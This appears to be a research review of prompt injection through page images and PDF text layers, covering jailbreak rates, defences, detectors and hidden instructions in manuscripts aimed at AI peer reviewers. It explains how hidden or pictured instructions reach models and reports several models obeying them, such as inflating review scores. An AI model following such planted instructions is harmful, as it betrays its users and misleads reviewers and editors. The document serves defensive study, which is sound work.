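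Putting a long document into a single image can make the task itself fail. In a test on seven tasks with long tool outputs, fitting each output into one image cut Claude Haiku 4.5's task success rate from 90% to 14%, in many cases because Anthropic's interface rejected the oversized image. Splitting the output over several images raised the rate to 99%. No attack worked on Haiku under any of these arrangements, so a tester who measured only the attack rate would have missed the problem.

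Some of the utility results on AgentDojo are harder to interpret. Under attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro's utility rose from 77.7% with text to 87.4% with images, at least partly because some of the attack wordings sent as text had disrupted the format of its replies. Grok 4.3's utility under attack fell from 87.1% to 72.7%. Misread pages are an unlikely explanation, because without attacks it fell only from 100% to 99.2%. The evaluation also repeats just 20 different user tasks, so one task can shift the average noticeably.

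In these experiments, the text version was complete and the image only reproduced it. Real documents often contain diagrams, screenshots and tables that text extraction loses. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) compared OCR text with page images of such documents on four commercial models. Using page images instead of text raised average accuracy across the models from 63% to 70% on a company's support articles and from 57% to 66% on a public set of long PDFs. By contrast, *Which Source Wins?* (2026) cites several studies in which models did worse on problems presented as images. Which version works better probably depends largely on whether the text is missing anything.

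Images also took longer to process and cost more. For whole documents, Pottanigari and colleagues measured an average of 7.0 seconds per question with images, compared with 3.7 with text, at nearly double the cost. The increase was smaller in Zhang and colleagues' agent tests, at 26% to 55%, because system prompts and tool descriptions stayed as text.

### Are images the weaker channel?

Researchers often say that multimodal models are easier to attack through images than through text, because developers have done most of their safety training on text. The evidence comes mainly from jailbreak tests, which measure whether the model refuses a harmful request.

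Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, gave harmful instructions to LLaVA-CoT, an open model that reasons before it answers. The attack success rate was 55.6% for typed instructions and 70.1% for the same instructions in a picture. Adding a typed warning that told the model to refuse cut the rate to 0% for typed instructions, but only to 51.5% for pictures. The difference with the warning is large, but the format of the instruction may not be the only cause. The text condition had no picture, and as Yousaf and colleagues point out, LLaVA-CoT then runs without its multimodal reasoning mode.

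Other models show a smaller gap or none. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in ten open models. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79.2% of typed harmful requests, but only 61.7% when the harmful text was in a picture. Qwen3-VL-32B refused about 98% either way, and Gemma-4-31B refused more often when the text was in a picture (99.5% against 94.5%). The picture came with a neutral typed question, so this isn't a strictly matched comparison either.

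The configuration matters as well. In tests by Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Qwen3-VL-4B fully complied with 28% of harmful requests in pictures and the larger Qwen3-VL-8B with 4%. A system prompt that spelled out safety rules and applied them to instructions in images reduced this to 14% and 0%. (They didn't test typed versions of these requests, so the figures don't measure a gap.)

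In both paired studies, models obeyed a third party's fixed instruction less often when it came in an image than as text. The phrase "images are the weaker channel" is therefore misleading about prompt injection, though it fairly describes refusals in some models.

Zhang and colleagues reconcile the two findings by treating refusal and obedience as separate behaviours, both of which can be weaker for images. A simple model shows how this works. Let *o* be the chance that a model takes up an instruction and *r* the chance that it then refuses because the request is harmful. The instruction succeeds with probability

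*o* × (1 − *r*).

In many visual jailbreaks, the user types a request to follow the picture, so the picture needs no authority of its own. *o* is then close to 1, and the result depends on *r*. An injected instruction competes with the user's request, so the result depends heavily on *o*. If the instruction only asks for an extra line, the model has nothing to refuse and *r* is close to 0.

With invented values, the results could look like this:

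| | Text | Image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes up an injected instruction (*o*) | 80% | 20% |
| Refuses a harmful request (*r*) | 90% | 60% |
| A jailbreak succeeds (*o* = 1) | 10% | 40% |
| A harmless-looking injection succeeds (*r* = 0) | 80% | 20% |
| An openly harmful injection succeeds | 8% | 8% |

In this example, images are four times as dangerous as text for jailbreaks but a quarter as dangerous for harmless-looking injections. For an injection that asks for something openly harmful, the two effects happen to cancel out, though with slightly different values either route could be worse. The clerk's company therefore can't use a jailbreak result to decide which route is safer for its invoices.

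Zhang and colleagues' first tests, which used harmless instructions, fit this account. Models almost always followed an instruction in a picture when nothing competed with it, and usually ignored it when the user's text asked for something else.

Models do sometimes follow text in an image instead of the user's instruction, though. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) asked models to copy out the text in a picture, where the text was itself a task. Shown a request to classify a restaurant review, Qwen3-VL-8B answered that the review was negative instead of copying the request. Including such items lowered MiMo-VL-7B's average score on the whole benchmark from 71.4 to 64.7, while Qwen3.5-35B's hardly changed (74.6 and 74.5). These averages show that models differ, but not how often each one did the task in the picture instead of copying it.

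*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an image could make an attack succeed where text alone had failed. Its adaptive image attacks obtained unauthorised tool calls from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 47% of cases.

### Drawing text as an image as a defence

Zhang and colleagues used the gap as the basis for a defence. Their software converts all untrusted text to images before the model receives it and leaves the system prompt and the user's request as text. A developer can add this to an existing system without retraining the model. Uploading a PDF doesn't have the same effect, because the large providers usually send the model its extracted text along with the page images.

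They compared it with three earlier defences on DirectInject, using three new attack wordings. The table gives the range of success rates across GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.4–87.5% | 96–99% |
| PromptLocate (finds and deletes injections) | 71.4–85.7% | 94–99% |
| DataSentinel (blocks suspicious documents) | 58.9–69.6% | Not measured |
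| DataFilter (rewrites documents) | 12.5–32.1% | 87–88% |
| Drawing the text as an image | 3.6% | 99–100% |

The 3.6% is two of the 56 combinations on each model. The result is impressive, but the comparison leaves out Grok, Gemini and Qwen, the models on which drawing the text had worked least well. Nobody tuned the attacks to each defence, either. The benefit may also shrink as developers train models to act on the content of images, since Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction training that is mostly text.

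Zhang and colleagues state that their defence offers no protection for material that arrives as an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned PDF. If the clerk's system already reads scans as page images, there is no text to convert, so an instruction on a scanned invoice reaches the model exactly as it would without the defence.

The company also cannot use the image rates in these studies as estimates for its scans. In both experiments the attacker chose only the words, and the researchers' software drew them in a plain style. Someone who sends a scan or a photograph controls the whole picture, including the size and position of the instruction.

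## Telling an unread instruction from one that was read and not followed

When Liu and colleagues sent GPT-5-nano their documents as text, it added the attacker's line 78% of the time, but when they sent the pages as images, it never did. We can't tell from the attack's success rate alone whether the model failed to read the instruction in the images or read it and answered only the user's question.

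### Why the reason matters

An injected instruction in a picture works only if the model reads it and then follows it. Leaving refusals aside,

attack success rate = *ℓ* × *f*,

where *ℓ* is the share of instructions that the model reads and *f* is the share of those that it follows. Suppose two systems each obey 20% of the instructions on the clerk's scanned invoices, for different reasons (the figures are invented):

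| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the instruction (*ℓ*) | 25% | 100% |
| Follows what it reads (*f*) | 80% | 20% |
| Attack success today | 20% | 20% |
| Attack success if every page becomes legible | 80% | 20% |
| Attack success if training raises *f* to 80% | 20% | 80% |

A sharper scanner or a better vision encoder would quadruple the attack success rate on system A but would not change it on system B. The risk for system B is that training could make the model more likely to act on text it reads in images. System A presumably misreads many totals too, so its low attack success rate should not be considered a security feature.

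Poor reading probably protected many early models, since Kimura and colleagues found that models with better character recognition were easier to hijack. It still gives some protection, because larger type and sharper page images made Qwen3-VL-8B replace more of its answers.

### Transcribing, identifying and executing

To separate reading from following, Liu and colleagues gave three models several tasks on the same 90 sources. In the transcription task, the model had to copy out the injected passage word for word without carrying it out. In the identification task, it had to choose which of four operations the passage asked for and give the exact marker or phrase. Execution was the usual attack trial, with the user's original question. These are the results for page images:

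| Model and instruction | Transcribes | Identifies | Executes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, added line | 91.11% | 91.11% | 37.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, changed format | 97.78% | 93.33% | 57.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replaced answer | 95.56% | 98.89% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, added line | 51.75% | 64.44% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, changed format | 54.44% | 55.40% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, replaced answer | 36.58% | 85.56% | 2.22% |
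| Qwen3-VL-8B, added line | 66.86% | 6.67% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, changed format | 71.97% | 24.44% | 2.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replaced answer | 75.56% | 48.89% | 76.67% |

Gemini's results are the clearest. It transcribed 91.11% of the instructions to add a line and executed 37.78%, so on at least 53% of the pages it could transcribe the instruction but didn't follow it. It could also transcribe nearly all the instructions to replace the answer but obeyed none of them, which illegible text can't explain.

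GPT-5-nano is a mixed case. It identified every added-line instruction when the document came as text but only 64% from page images, so it probably failed to read some of them. That doesn't fully explain why it never added the line when given page images. It followed 82% of these instructions as text, and if it had followed the ones it could transcribe from images at the same rate, it would have added the line on over 40% of the pages.

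A low transcription score doesn't always mean that the model failed to read the instruction. Qwen transcribed 75.56% of the instructions to replace the answer from page images, but only 1.11% from plain text. The text score was low because Qwen carried out the instruction instead of copying it in 89 of 90 replies, and this task counts that as a failure. Gemini's transcription score for added lines was also lower with text (51%) than with images (91%), probably for the same reason. A tester who gets a low score should therefore read the failed responses. Garbled words suggest that the model misread the instruction, while the attacker's phrase on its own suggests that the model obeyed it.

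A low identification score doesn't necessarily mean that a model couldn't read the instruction. Qwen identified only 9% of the added-line instructions in plain text, where legibility isn't an issue, so its 7% score on images is weak evidence about how well it read them. It also replaced its answer on 77% of page images but identified only 49% of the instructions in them, so it can follow an instruction that it can't correctly classify.

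The transcription score shows that the model can read the instruction, but not that it did so during the attack. A request to transcribe a passage directs the model to that passage, whereas a model answering a question about a long document may make little use of a sentence in the middle of it.

### Replacing the page with a transcript

Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen OCR transcripts in place of the page images. On the 89 sources with results for every version, Qwen carried out instructions to add a line or change the format in 70.96% of trials with the original text, 41.80% with the transcript and 1.11% with the page image. Replacing the image with the text a program could recognise in it, errors included, was enough to raise the rate from about 1% to 42%.

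Correcting the recognition errors inside the instruction hardly changed how often Qwen attempted it, so those errors don't seem to explain much of the 29-point drop from original text to transcript, either. Errors elsewhere in the transcript or the loss of the layout may have contributed.

The OCR program might read more accurately than Qwen, but Qwen transcribed about 70% of these instructions from the page images. If reading were the only obstacle, we'd expect Qwen to execute about half of them (0.7 × 0.7).

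Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, ran a similar test in which the model wrote its own transcript, though they used harmless tasks rather than injections. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94% of a set of school maths problems when they came as text and 31% when they came as pictures. When it transcribed the pictures and then received its own transcripts as text, it solved 95%. It could evidently read the problems, but its responses averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for pictures. In most cases where models did worse with pictures, they had skipped the working. Across all models and tasks, errors in the transcripts barely predicted accuracy (a correlation of 0.16).

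This difference isn't universal, as GPT-5.2 solved about 96% of the maths problems in either form. For Qwen, though, the results of the two studies agree. If the clerk's company used an OCR program to convert scans to text so that Qwen could read them better, it could lose most of the protection that page images gave against added lines and changed formats.

### Changing the request and keeping the page

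If the page stays the same and only the user's message changes, legibility can't explain a difference in the results. Liu and colleagues had the user either permit or forbid the operation requested in the document, without repeating what it was. Gemini carried it out on 100% of the page images when the user permitted it, and at a low rate when the user forbade it. The user's message didn't contain the marker, so Gemini must have read it in the image each time it carried out the operation. Both versions of the message referred to the document's instruction, so extra attention to the passage is unlikely to explain the difference. This largely answers the objection to the transcription test, at least for Gemini.

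Permission also made Qwen add lines and change formats far more often when it was given page images. With text, Qwen followed the document's instructions nearly every time even when the user had forbidden it, so permission could raise the rate only slightly. GPT-5-nano came close to 100% with text once it had permission but stayed far lower with images. Some of its zeros may therefore be due to poor reading, or it may read instructions in images but not follow them even with permission.

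The conflicting harmless instructions that Zhang and colleagues tested also help here. Their six models could evidently read the pictured instructions, since they followed them when nothing competed. Both instructions in a pair had the same framing, the order varied, and there was no system prompt to favour either, so the models' preference for the typed one must have come from the format. (A short instruction like this is presumably much harder to overlook than one sentence in the middle of an invoice.)

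Developers often want a system to read an instruction without following it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude should treat instructions in documents and emails as information rather than commands, and take them into account when deciding how to act on the guidance of the people it works for. Permission therefore matters. If the clerk asks the system to complete a supplier's form according to the notes printed on it, following the notes is part of the trusted task. An ideal model would always follow them when the user permits it and never when the user forbids it, whether they arrived as text or as an image.

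### What happens inside Qwen

Qwen3-VL-8B is an open model, so Liu and colleagues could examine how it processes an instruction internally. Its language model holds a vector for each piece of text or image and updates these vectors in 36 successive layers. The researchers ran Qwen on documents containing an instruction and on versions with a neutral description in its place. They then added the difference between the two sets of vectors to the neutral run, at the description's position in an early layer.

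Qwen then sometimes carried out an operation that nothing in the document told it to do. Random changes of the same size never had this effect, and neither did the same difference at other positions. This is good evidence that these early vectors carry the instruction and help cause the behaviour. The effect was weaker with images than with text. Among images, it was strongest for replaced answers and weakest for added lines, which matches how often the actual attacks worked.

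The researchers also removed the difference from runs that contained an instruction, and Qwen stopped obeying. This is weaker evidence, because it is easier to break a behaviour than to produce one, and random changes also sometimes stopped Qwen from obeying pictured instructions.

Another experiment used instructions that named one of two codes. A simple classifier identified the code in 98% of runs from the vectors at the position of a pictured instruction, so the information had reached the language model. But when the researchers swapped in the vectors from an instruction naming the other code, Qwen's answers switched to that code when the document was text and not when it was an image.

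A further test suggests why. The researchers blocked the rest of the model's input and output from drawing on the vectors at the instruction's position. With text, exact success for added lines fell from 91% to zero. With images, it fell from 53% to 47%, and reached zero only when they blocked the whole page containing the instruction. (The setup differed from the main experiment, in which Qwen rarely added a line from an image.) The vision encoder processes the whole page before the language model receives it, and apparently spreads the instruction's content into the vectors for other parts of the page. A filter that deleted only the vectors at the instruction's position would therefore probably fail. Erasing the instruction from the image before encoding should work better.

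*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from five text-only models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the main test model, a classifier could detect an attack from the first layer onwards, but changing the vectors had little effect on whether the model complied until the second half of the network. At the most effective layer, the researchers replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. Across the models with reported results, this stopped 77% to 92% of the responses that would otherwise have complied.

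So detecting an attack and acting on it seem to be partly separate inside these models too. But those attacks came in the user's message. When Wen and colleagues put instructions inside retrieved documents, which is closer to the invoice example, the same replacement worked no better than a random change of equal size.

The image analysis covers one open model, Qwen, which has eight billion parameters. Qwen is unusual because it was the only one of the six models that replaced most of its answers when a page image contained an instruction to do so. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Gemini or GPT-5-nano, whose internals are private, so we don't know whether those models also spread an instruction across the page.

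### How training could produce the gap, and remove it

Zhang and colleagues think the gap comes from instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on requests paired with good responses. Nearly all of these requests are text, while pictures are mostly there for the model to describe or answer questions about. A model trained this way would learn to follow instructions in text and to report on pictures.

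To test this, they compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, using the unauthorised tool calls in DirectInject:

| Model | Attack success with text, before → after | Attack success with images, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0% → 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

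The gap between text and images widened after instruction tuning in all four models, greatly in Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B but by less than five percentage points in the other two. InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap of nearly 48 points before tuning, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the comparison is only correlational, because the released versions differ in everything their developers did after the initial training. A model without instruction tuning may also fail simply because it is bad at making tool calls.

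Their second experiment is more convincing because they changed the training themselves. They trained three open models to answer about 12,000 ordinary instructions, each drawn as an image, with no attacks in the data. Afterwards, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on every model. They left the vision encoders unchanged, so better vision is an unlikely cause, although the language part of each model may have learned to use the encoder's output better.

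Zhang and colleagues didn't train the models on the same amount of typed instructions as a control, nor did they measure attacks sent as text after the training. The models may have become more likely to follow instructions in general, so the gap between text and images might not have narrowed. The experiment does show that harmless training can weaken a model's resistance to instructions in images.

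Sun and colleagues found that similar training can quickly close a gap between text and images in ordinary performance. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to reproduce its own solutions to written maths problems when it saw the same problems as pictures. Its score on the pictured problems rose from 31% to 93%, almost the same as for text, again without any change to the vision encoder. They didn't test injections, so this isn't direct evidence about security, but it suggests that some large differences between text and images are learned in training and that a developer can remove them with fairly little effort.

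Developers have good reasons to train models to act on what they see in images. Users want to photograph a worksheet and have the model do the exercises, and an agent that operates a computer has to act on what is on the screen. Training for such tasks could raise *f* for pictured instructions as a side effect, and better vision encoders could raise *ℓ*. Developers can also train models to ignore a third party's instructions however they arrive. Claude Haiku 5.5 already followed very few of the fixed attacks as text, so its risk would rise much less if pictured attacks came to work as often as text ones. But a company that relies on pictured attacks working less often should repeat its tests with every new model version, even if the release notes mention only better document reading.

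## Checking what the model receives from a PDF

In the experiments on page images and plain text, the researchers knew what each model received because they prepared both versions themselves. Someone who uploads a PDF to a commercial service usually doesn't know. The service extracts the text without showing it to the user, and the extracted text can differ from what appears on the page.

### One file, two readings

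A PDF viewer follows the file's drawing instructions to display letters, lines and pictures on a page. A text extractor works out which characters the file stores and in what order. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the PDF standard lets these two processes use different parts of the file and doesn't require their results to agree. This separation is older than language models and has good uses, such as letting software read pages aloud to blind people.

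A mismatch between a PDF's visible page and its text layer becomes a problem when a person checks one and a machine acts on the other. Suppose an invoice shows a total of €1,200 on the page while its text layer contains €2,100. A clerk looks at the page and finds nothing wrong, but a system that relies on the extracted text reports €2,100. Such a mismatch can be accidental, for example when a scan's text layer contains OCR errors or an extractor reads a two-column page in the wrong order.

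### Twenty-five mismatches on seven services

Liu and Ming looked for points where the text a PDF displays can differ from the text extracted from it, and confirmed 25 kinds of mismatch. In some, the extractor returns text that the page doesn't show. In others, everything on the page stays visible, but the extractor returns different characters or a different word order. A filter that removes hidden text can't stop the second kind, because no text is hidden.

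They first ran test files through 16 PDF processing programs. Each of the 25 mismatches worked on at least one program. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, with 9, and the open-source library PDFium had the most, with 22.

Next, they tested seven commercial services through each company's programming interface (API) for developers. The trusted task was to summarise a short news article or answer a question about a document. Only the extracted text contained a harmless false claim or wrong answer, and a mismatch counted as exposed if the model repeated this content as fact in at least one of ten calls. Each service exposed between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches.

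Liu and Ming counted a combination of mismatch, task and service as successful if it worked at least once in ten tries. That could exaggerate the problem, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations worked at least eight times. The clean baseline is also convincing, because the planted content never appeared in 1,260 runs of the same documents without the mismatches.

GPT-5.4's result of 21 out of 25 means that 21 kinds of mismatch can get text to the model that a person wouldn't see on the page. It isn't an attack success rate of 84%, because the planted strings contained no instructions, and Liu and Ming say their study doesn't cover whether a model obeys them. A model that repeats a false claim from its document might still refuse to follow an instruction delivered the same way.

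In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave the assistants Claude and Codex two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. One version's text layer also contained a sixth problem and other requests, including ones to identify the model and repeat a certain phrase. Both assistants solved the sixth problem, and neither visibly carried out the other requests. Claude noted that the problem was missing from the printed page. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the experiment can't show how often this happens, but the hidden text reached both assistants, and they acted on only some of it.

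### The same model by API, cloud, web and local program

Liu and Ming then tested the same models through different products. The table shows how many of the 25 mismatches each one exposed.

| Model | Company's own API | Another company's cloud | Web chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | Not tested | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
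| Gemini 3 | 12 | Not tested | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | Not tested | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | Not tested | 14 |

(Qwen is missing because the API and web tests used different Qwen models.)

A difference of one or two is too small to mean much, especially because Liu and Ming did the web tests by hand. The larger differences are hard to attribute to the model, which was nominally the same. Conversely, three Anthropic models of very different ability (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) exposed the same 15 mismatches through the API. The software that prepares the file evidently matters more here than the model.

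Running a model on one's own computer doesn't remove the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing this, showed 16 and 17 mismatches respectively. These figures aren't quite comparable with those in the table because, for these programs, Liu and Ming checked whether the planted text reached the model's input rather than whether it appeared in an answer.

Supplying page images alongside the text may not be enough either. According to Anthropic's documentation, its PDF support sends the model both, so Sonnet presumably received an image of the correct page in many of these trials and still repeated the planted content.

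Gemini's web chat exposed none of the mismatches in the table's tests, which used one-page documents. When Liu and Ming added harmless pages in front of the altered one, the web chat still exposed none at 40 and 80 pages, but it exposed 21 at 120 pages. It had probably switched from page images to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, with no sign to the user. If the clerk's company tested the service with a single invoice, it could miss this problem and then upload a year's invoices as one file.

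*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found a similar difference between services a year earlier. ChatGPT's web chat could answer a question about invisible text in a PDF, but Gemini's could not. Mistral's OCR service passed on the invisible text when it received the PDF itself, but not when it received the same page as an image. A service that works only from page images, whatever the document's length, is therefore well defended against text that people can't see, but not against instructions in legible small print.

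### Detectors and matched harmless files

A company could also screen PDFs for hidden instructions before a model reads them. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes a collection of 29,322 PDFs for testing detectors that do this. The files come from 4,983 synthetic one-page base documents, such as invoices, memos, forms and course handouts. Of these files, 9,774 contain hidden instructions. The other 19,548 are harmless and include clean originals as well as matched files, which are harmless variants of the same base documents as the injected files.

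Matching the files controls for everything the two versions share, such as subject, template and layout. If most of the injected files were invoices and most of the harmless ones were memos, a detector could score well by recognising invoices. Matching also makes it harder for a detector to succeed by spotting traces of the software that produced the collection. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also kept all versions of each base document together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector couldn't memorise a document in training and recognise it in testing.

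They tested six detectors on 2,919 files, of which 973 contained an injection:

| Detector | What it examines | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier from Meta | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | File structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | Known warning signs | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | File structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | Document features and cleaned text | 0.960 |
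| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |

F1 combines the share of flagged files that contain an injection with the share of injected files that the detector flags. Since a third of the test files were injected, flagging every file would give an F1 of 0.5. Logistic regression scored about the same, so it was about as useful as no detector. PromptGuard scored even lower because it missed three quarters of the injected files, although most of the files it flagged did contain an injection.

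The word-frequency model's perfect score is the least trustworthy. Thienpreecha and Subramanian had put a fixed marker next to each hidden instruction to check their own files, and the model relied on this marker and other artificial phrases. It would presumably do much worse on an attacker's file, which has no such marker. The hybrid detector received the text with the markers removed. When they retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, its F1 fell to 0.500, so its usual score reflects a real link between the text and the labels.

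The hybrid detector missed only 2 injected files but raised false alarms on 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. Almost all of the 78 must have been matched files. Its accuracy on the injected and matched files alone was 95.9%, or about 80 errors in 1,946 files, and only two of those errors were missed injections. Its false alarm rate was thus about 8% on matched files and practically zero on clean originals. A test without matched files would have revealed almost none of these false alarms.

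The paper also reports that the detector scored the injected file above its matched partner in 100% of pairs. This is useful evidence that the detector responds to the injection, but a company that receives an invoice has no harmless version to compare it with.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that their detector would work on real-world PDFs, on scanned documents, in systems that rely on OCR, or against attackers who adapt to it. They also don't claim that it recognises new hiding methods. For one family of methods left out of training, it scored the injected file higher in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. They didn't test whether a model given the files would follow the injected instructions.

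### False alarms when attacks are rare

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that searches the extracted text for phrases that resemble instructions to an AI. If it finds one, it draws that part of the page as an image, runs OCR on it and compares the two texts. It raises an alarm only if the suspicious words are missing from the visible page. An article that prints examples of prompt injection therefore shouldn't set it off. A legible instruction on the clerk's invoice wouldn't either, because the tool detects only hidden instructions.

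Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents. Of these, 26 were his own test files, and the tool detected the hidden text in all of them. Another 119 were real documents from the web, such as CVs and preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). The tool found the hidden instruction in all 113 that had one and did not flag the six with visible instructions. However, Murray had found many of these documents by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list, so the result is little evidence of how well the tool detects unusual wording.

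The remaining 3,257 documents were the papers accepted by ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. PhantomLint flagged three, all wrongly, which gives a false alarm rate of 3 / 3,257, or about 0.092%. Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in some of them, yet PhantomLint found none. Either the authors had since replaced their files or the tool missed a few, but Murray doesn't say which.

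A rate of 0.092% sounds negligible, but its practical meaning depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a company receives 100,000 PDFs, of which 10 contain a hidden instruction, and the detector finds all 10:

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.00092 ≈ 92

share of alarms that are real = 10 / (10 + 92) ≈ 10%.

About nine in ten alarms would be false. That is tolerable if a person checks each of the 102 flagged files, but not if the system automatically rejects them and reports the suppliers for fraud. The hybrid detector's 4% false-alarm rate would produce about 4,000 false alarms for the same 10 attacks.

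The estimate of 92 false alarms is rough because it is based on only three observed ones. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.27%, or about 20 to 270 false alarms. The company's files also differ from conference papers. All three observed false alarms involved OCR failures, which are probably more common on poor scans. Speed could be another obstacle. The tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper on Murray's laptop, so 100,000 papers would take about 79 days, though several computers could share the work.

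Liu and Ming's scanner takes less than a third of a second per file because it looks only for features that make a mismatch possible. It flagged all 25 of their test files, but they had written its rules for those files. It also gave 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers a high-confidence warning for one family of mismatches. They inspected 30 of these warnings and found them all harmless, mostly by-products of common typesetting software. The possibility of a mismatch is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has tampered with a file.

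### Hidden instructions in academic manuscripts

Academic papers provide most of the public evidence of hidden instructions outside the laboratory. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) examined 18 preprints with hidden text aimed at AI reviewers. Whoever hid the text seems to have hoped that a reviewer would upload the paper to a chatbot and ask for an assessment.

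Some of these instructions have also reached journals. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) describes an October 2026 article in a Taylor & Francis biomechanics journal that still contained several demands for a favourable review. The publisher retracted it in November for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) covers the same case and another, in which Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct, found a tiny instruction inside a figure in a preprint. The journal version no longer contained the instruction.

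Publication of the biomechanics article doesn't show that the instruction in it worked. Human reviewers may have recommended the article without noticing the text, and an AI reviewer might have recommended it even without the instruction. A retraction for breaking the rules doesn't show whether the instruction worked either.

Finding an instruction doesn't show who put it there, either. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, another machine-learning conference, added hidden instructions to the papers they sent out, to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he blamed its authors for the hidden text, but changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper. Authors sometimes add instructions for the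 same purpose. ICML 2026 forbids authors to use prompt injection but doesn't penalise instructions that only detect AI reviewing.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest field test so far, in which ICML's organisers put a hidden instruction in every submitted PDF. The instruction asked any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. The phrases were drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. Among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, the organisers found 795 reviews that broke the rules, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, and a person checked each of them.

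This is strong evidence that AI tools in ordinary use follow hidden instructions, because it happened hundreds of times with whatever tools the reviewers had chosen. We can't calculate a success rate from it, because nobody knows how many reviewers uploaded a PDF and got a review without the phrases, or removed them. In the organisers' own tests beforehand, most models complied more than 80% of the time. Adding two phrases to a review is also a much smaller change than raising its score. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result, but it did so to penalise the reviewers who had submitted them and had broken the reviewing rules.

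### Effects on automated reviews

Testing whether hidden instructions make reviews more favourable requires comparing reviews of the same paper with and without them. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o, using an instruction like those found in real preprints. The reviews were already very positive without the instruction, so the study could not show that asking for a positive review had any effect. The reviews also still highlighted weaknesses when the instruction said not to.

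Keuper got around this ceiling by testing an instruction to be negative as well. He used 1,000 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The table shows how often some of his models gave a paper a score in favour of acceptance:

| Model | No instruction | Told to be positive | Told to be negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
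| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The negative instruction shows that the injected text controlled Mistral Medium's verdict completely, although the positive instruction appeared to have almost no effect. Llama's apparent resistance is less impressive because over half of its reviews contained scores that don't exist on the conference's scale. For comparison, 43% of the human reviewers' scores favoured acceptance. Keuper added the instruction to the text after extraction, so the experiment tests whether the models obey it, not whether hidden text would survive extraction from the PDF.

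Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 machine-learning papers with and without an instruction hidden in the PDF. Among papers that first received less than 8 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for about 74% at each of three conferences when the instruction was present, while GPT-5.4 did so for only 7% to 13%. Even that may overstate the effect on GPT-5.4, because the paper doesn't report a second set of reviews without the instruction, which would show how often scores rise by chance. The choice of papers also mattered, as GPT-4o-mini raised its score for 92% of the papers from ICLR 2023 but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025.

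In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden instruction raised the mean rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. This small average could reflect a slight rise for every paper or a large rise for a few, and only a large rise would be likely to change a recommendation.

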